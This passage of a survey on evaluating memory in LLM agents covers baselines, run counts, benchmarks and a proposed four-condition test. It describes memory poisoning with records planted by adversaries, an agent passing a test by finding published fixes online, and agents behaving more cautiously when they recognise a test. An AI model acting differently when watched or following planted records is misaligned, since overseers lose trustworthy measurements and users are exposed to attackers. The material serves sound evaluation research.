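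*STRATA* (2026) describes a case of this kind in ScienceWorld's simulated experiments. A memory system retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking but opposite goal. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved the same kind of task.

### Making sure that memory caused the difference

A comparison with a no-memory baseline measures the effect of memory only if the two versions differ in nothing else. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, describe how their own tests of a question-answering system went wrong:

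- The system stored records but never read them, so both versions had been running without memory.
- When the researchers repeated a test, the system could retrieve its own earlier answers. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored record.
- Memory seemed to raise accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 37 percentage points, because the researchers had corrected the step that reads the chosen letter in only one version. With the same step in both, the gain was 1 point.

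After these corrections, memory had no detectable effect on accuracy. But the test was very unlikely to find one, because its questions were unrelated and only 24% had an earlier record similar enough to retrieve. Son and colleagues recommend counting how often the agent reads its memory, searching the memory bank with the test questions beforehand, and checking that the requests sent by the two versions differ in only one field.

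Agents can also pass a memory test without using memory as intended. When Chen and colleagues left web access open, their agent, running without memory, often found the published fixes and solved 93.3% of 344 tasks. When they blocked the sources of those fixes, it solved 73.2%.

Memory also uses extra computation, so the baseline should be allowed to use that computation in another way. In Xu and colleagues' 8,000 coding runs, one memory system nearly quadrupled the cost of a run without measurably changing the success rate. As a control for CounterMem, Pu and colleagues gave an agent without memory extra attempts at each task. On gpt-oss-120b, averaged over four kinds of task, the agent scored 39.0 with ordinary attempts, 37.5 with extra attempts and 57.5 with CounterMem. CounterMem used fewer than half as many tokens as the extra attempts, but that count leaves out the training of its selector.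 The control also probably chose badly among its attempts, since it scored below the ordinary agent.

Adding any text to a prompt can change the result, so another control is to add irrelevant text of the same length as the memory. Yang and colleagues measured the value of web pages as records. They didn't include this control, but they paired records with randomly chosen questions. Those records turned 11.8% of wrong answers right and 14.5% of right answers wrong. Some of the pages may have been relevant, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of merely adding text. Harm should be measured as a share of the tasks an agent solves without memory, as it is here, because those are the only tasks that memory can cause it to fail.

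To compare gates, a developer should save the records a search returns and give the same ones to every gate. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from the search. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four points at which a useful record can fail: the system may not keep it, the system may not retrieve it, the agent may not use it, or using it may make no difference. When every gate receives the same records, only the last two can vary between gates.

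Taking the better of two runs for each task, one with memory and one without, overestimates what a perfect gate would achieve. In the example, it gives 878 successes instead of 735, because it also counts runs that succeeded by luck. Even if memory had no effect, this method would give 840 successes. A developer should use one set of runs to decide which tasks memory helps and a separate set to score the result.

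Supplying the right record is also different from having a perfect gate. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) gave agents exactly the records each task needed, and they still made mistakes in applying them to tools and documents. In the REM experiments by Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 did worse with a document made from the labelled run than with no record, so a perfect gate would sometimes have withheld the document. Two of the 99 tasks had no labelled run to supply, which lowered the supposed upper bound by up to a percentage point.

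### How many runs a comparison needs

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested whether a coding agent running on Gemma 4 31B would fix more bugs if reminded of its latest finding after software had cut that finding from the prompt. On 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. On 50 new tasks, it solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without, a loss of 10 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. When Renor ran the agent twice without the reminder, 9 of the 48 tasks had different outcomes.

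That last figure shows how large a test has to be. If a share *d* of tasks changes outcome between identical runs, the standard error of a difference measured on *n* tasks is about

√(*d*/*n*).

With *d* = 0.1875 and *n* = 48, the standard error is 6.25 points. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which here is 17.5 points. Detecting a 5-point effect with the same probability would take about 588 tasks with one run of each kind. If memory had the same effect on every task, about 147 tasks with four runs of each kind would be enough.

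Even in a large test, success rates can hide the effects of individual records. In Xu and colleagues' study, 89 of the 383 runs in which a record helped the agent still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which a record did harm still succeeded. A model judged those effects, and it can be wrong, but it can identify a useful step or a false lead that the final result doesn't show.

### Histories that help or interfere

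To test whether an agent ignores the right memories, a developer has to know which past tasks harm its performance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PATH-Bench*, identified such tasks by experiment, using 120 code-writing tasks and 120 conversations that required tools. For each ordered pair of tasks in a set, they showed a model one task as a worked example and measured how much the model's score on the other changed, averaged over five runs. They did this with three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.0) and counted each model's result as a vote on whether the example raised, lowered or did not change the score. At least two of the three votes matched for about 85% of the pairs.

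In a vote, a tiny change counts as much as a large one. But the labels were still accurate when the researchers combined 3 to 12 examples. On code tasks, sets of helpful examples raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 8.8 to 13.7 points, and sets of harmful ones lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9 points.

Each test sequence follows one task, called the probe:

1. The agent attempts the probe with nothing in memory.
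2. It works through five tasks that help with the probe, then attempts the probe again.
3. It works through 100 more tasks, returning to the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. In a helpful history, 70% of the 100 tasks help with the probe. In an interfering history, 70% hinder it.

Attempts at the probe never enter memory, so the agent can't store its own answer and reuse it. The researchers tested eight agents with different kinds of memory, all on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the average score across all tasks, in percent.

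| Agent | Code, helpful history | Code, interfering | Tools, helpful history | Tools, interfering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 70.2 | 67.7 | 42.8 | 43.0 |
| BGE-M3 RAG | 70.0 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Clin | 68.9 | 67.1 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| AWM | 65.6 | 62.0 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| SimpleMem | 69.0 | 66.4 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| MemRL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
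| AutoSkill | 73.9 | 71.0 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| SkillClaw | 70.8 | 69.5 | 41.1 | 40.9 |

Only MemRL, which tracks how well each record has worked, beat the agent without memory in all four columns. AutoSkill was best on code but slightly worse than no memory on tools. Yang and colleagues suggest that detailed experience suits single-step coding, while general lessons suit longer conversations.

The columns for helpful and interfering histories contain different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure interference. A smaller experiment on code used the same probe in both conditions. All eight agents did better on the probe after five helpful tasks. After five harmful ones, four improved and four got worse. BGE-M3 RAG, which retrieves similar logs without further selection, lost 14.7 points. When helpful tasks followed the harmful ones, seven of the eight agents recovered, so recent experience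 mattered most.

### Selective Experience Use

Yang and colleagues then added a gate called Selective Experience Use. Before each task, a model reads the records the agent has retrieved and either keeps them unchanged, replaces them with a short summary of what carries over to the task, or ignores them. The model makes one choice for all the records, so it can't reject one outright and keep another unchanged.

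They tested the gate on HippoRAG-v2, AWM and AutoSkill, using 20 of the 50 sequences for each condition. Forgetting fell in all 12 combinations of agent, task type and history, by between 0.5 and 16.8 points. If *p*<sub>warm</sub> is the score on the probe after the five helpful tasks and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the score on a later attempt, forgetting is the average of

max(0, *p*<sub>warm</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>).

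This measure counts drops and ignores rises, so chance alone can produce a forgetting score above zero. If an agent always had a 50% chance of passing the probe, forgetting measured from single runs would average 25 points. HippoRAG-v2's forgetting score was 5.3 points on code with a helpful history, even though its average probe score was about 5 points higher than after the five helpful tasks.

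Lower forgetting also doesn't show that a gate is choosing well, because an agent that ignored all its records would have no learned skill to lose. Adding the gate lowered the average code score of AutoSkill, the best agent on code, by 2.2 points with helpful histories and 3.3 with interfering ones. The gate may have discarded or shortened skills that AutoSkill needed. AWM, which had done worse than no memory on code, gained 2.9 and 4.8 points respectively.

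### Failing to use a correct record

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured the opposite error. In their test, a user gives the agent a fact, such as an agreed refund, in one session and changes it in a later one. The agent then gets a task that requires the latest value, which it can get only from memory. Without memory, the agent almost never succeeded.

The researchers counted success only if the agent made the required change during the final session. In early trials, some agents had issued a refund as soon as the user mentioned it, and the test scored this as remembering.

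With gpt-4.1-mini and a similarity search, the retrieved records included the correct value in 55 of the final sessions. The agent acted on it in only 30 of those, a failure rate of 45%. An automatic check looked for the value in the agent's actions. A person reviewed 100 of these checks and found seven that had missed a value the agent had used, usually in a different format, so 45% may be slightly too high.

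The prompt often contained both the old value and the new one, and in some of these failures the agent chose the old value rather than ignoring memory altogether. Following a stale record and neglecting the current one can be the same mistake, so a test should record which value the agent used.

It worked better to remove the old value before the agent saw it. A memory system that rewrote its summary after each session gave success rates of 80% to 100% across three models and three kinds of work, compared with 30% to 95% for similarity search. Giving the agent full transcripts also worked well when facts had changed, but the most economical memory system for each kind of work gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much extra success per dollar as full transcripts did.

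An agent can also show good judgement by declining to act on a correct value. With full transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of customer-support tasks with changed facts, compared with 100% for the three main models. It quoted the right refund but declined to pay it, because the only evidence was its own earlier messages repeating the user's claim. Mishra and Mishra scored this as failure, though many companies would want an agent to ask a supervisor.

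*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both overuse and underuse of memory in the same answers. It labelled each statement in memory by whether it should have no influence, some influence or a decisive influence on the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one statement too much influence in 53% of its answers and at least one too little in 36%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B overused memory in 50% of its answers and underused it in 62%. A test that counted only overuse would have ranked Qwen3-8B above GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better overall.

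### A test that crosses four conditions

A fuller test would vary four things independently: whether the record applies, whether the stakes are low or high, whether the record is honest or planted, and whether the task is familiar or new. That makes 16 combinations, and the agent should attempt every task with and without the record.

The database errors show how this could work. The record about releasing a connection applies to only one of them. The cases also vary in whether the agent works on a disposable copy or a live customer database, whether the record comes from its own past work or from a comment that an adversary left on a web page, and whether the repository is familiar or has different tools and file names. The table gives the right response for each kind of record, and that response is the same for familiar and new tasks.

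| Record | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and applies | Use it | Check that it applies, then use it |
| Honest but doesn't apply | Set it aside | Set it aside and take no irreversible step based on it |
| Planted but applies | Treat it as a lead to test | Act only if a trusted source confirms it |
| Planted and doesn't apply | Set it aside | Set it aside and report it |

If a test leaves out accurate information from untrusted sources, an agent could get full marks by rejecting everything from outside. Such information might be sound advice that an adversary planted to win trust, or a genuine change of address emailed by a stranger.

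Given the variation between runs that Renor measured, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 147 tasks per combination, or roughly 2,350 for all 16. Confirming an error rate below 1% takes 299 error-free cases in each high-stakes combination. The results should stay separate for each combination, because an overall average would depend on how many dangerous cases the developer chose to include.

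Existing benchmarks best cover cases where the records are honest and the tasks are familiar and low-stakes. Chen and colleagues compare related histories with unrelated ones, PATH-Bench compares helpful histories with interfering ones, and Pu and colleagues include tasks that resemble earlier ones but for which the old correction is wrong.

Existing tests cover new situations less completely. *MemTransfer* (2026) tests memory in a simulated warehouse by changing the starting point, making stored routes obsolete or supplying experience from other tasks. Some kinds of memory that did well from the original starting point did much worse when conditions changed. *EvoMemBench* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V3.2, found that experience carried over more reliably between tool-use environments than between household ones. STALE and the Memory Trust Gap experiments cover facts that have changed.

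Poisoning benchmarks cover planted records, but they mostly measure whether agents store harmful records or are influenced by them. Torres and colleagues, for example, found that agents stored 98% of planted records on average and that 60% of the records later influenced them. This result doesn't show whether the same agents would still use good information from an outside source.

The benchmarks cover high-stakes tasks least well. Liang and colleagues use permission notes to test whether an agent recognizes that an honest record doesn't apply to a more serious task, but an agent could pass by asking the user every time. None of these benchmarks tests all four conditions in combination, so they can't show whether an agent that handles look-alike errors well on a test copy of a database would also do so on a live one.

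Software could help fill gaps in the test by generating variations of existing cases. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) used this method to vary requests and memory contents, and found misuse of correct records that simpler tests had missed. Because such a search looks for failures, it can't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### If the agent recognises the test

An agent may be more careful than usual when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose it follows bad records 20% of the time in ordinary work but only 2% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, less than a third of the rate in ordinary work.

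Comparing runs with and without memory removes this error only if suspicion of being tested affects both equally. It may not, because a planted record or a strangely convenient permission could reveal the test. The refusals by Opus 4.8 show that a model can react to the pattern of a scenario as well as to the remembered value, though Mishra and Mishra attribute them to caution rather than to recognising a test.

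An agent that recognizes the test would distort the comparison between applicable and inapplicable records less. With balanced pairs like those suggested for training, the agent can't infer from being in a test whether the migration is stale, so it still has to check. A good result would then show that the agent can tell the two cases apart, but not that it will check in ordinary work.

The comparison between low and high stakes is more vulnerable to the agent recognizing the test, since an agent that knows the customer database is fake has no reason to protect it. One remedy is to replay real tasks in an isolated copy that keeps the original records and file names. Developers can also compare the results with logs of ordinary use, such as by checking whether the agent looks for another process holding the database as often in ordinary use as in the test.
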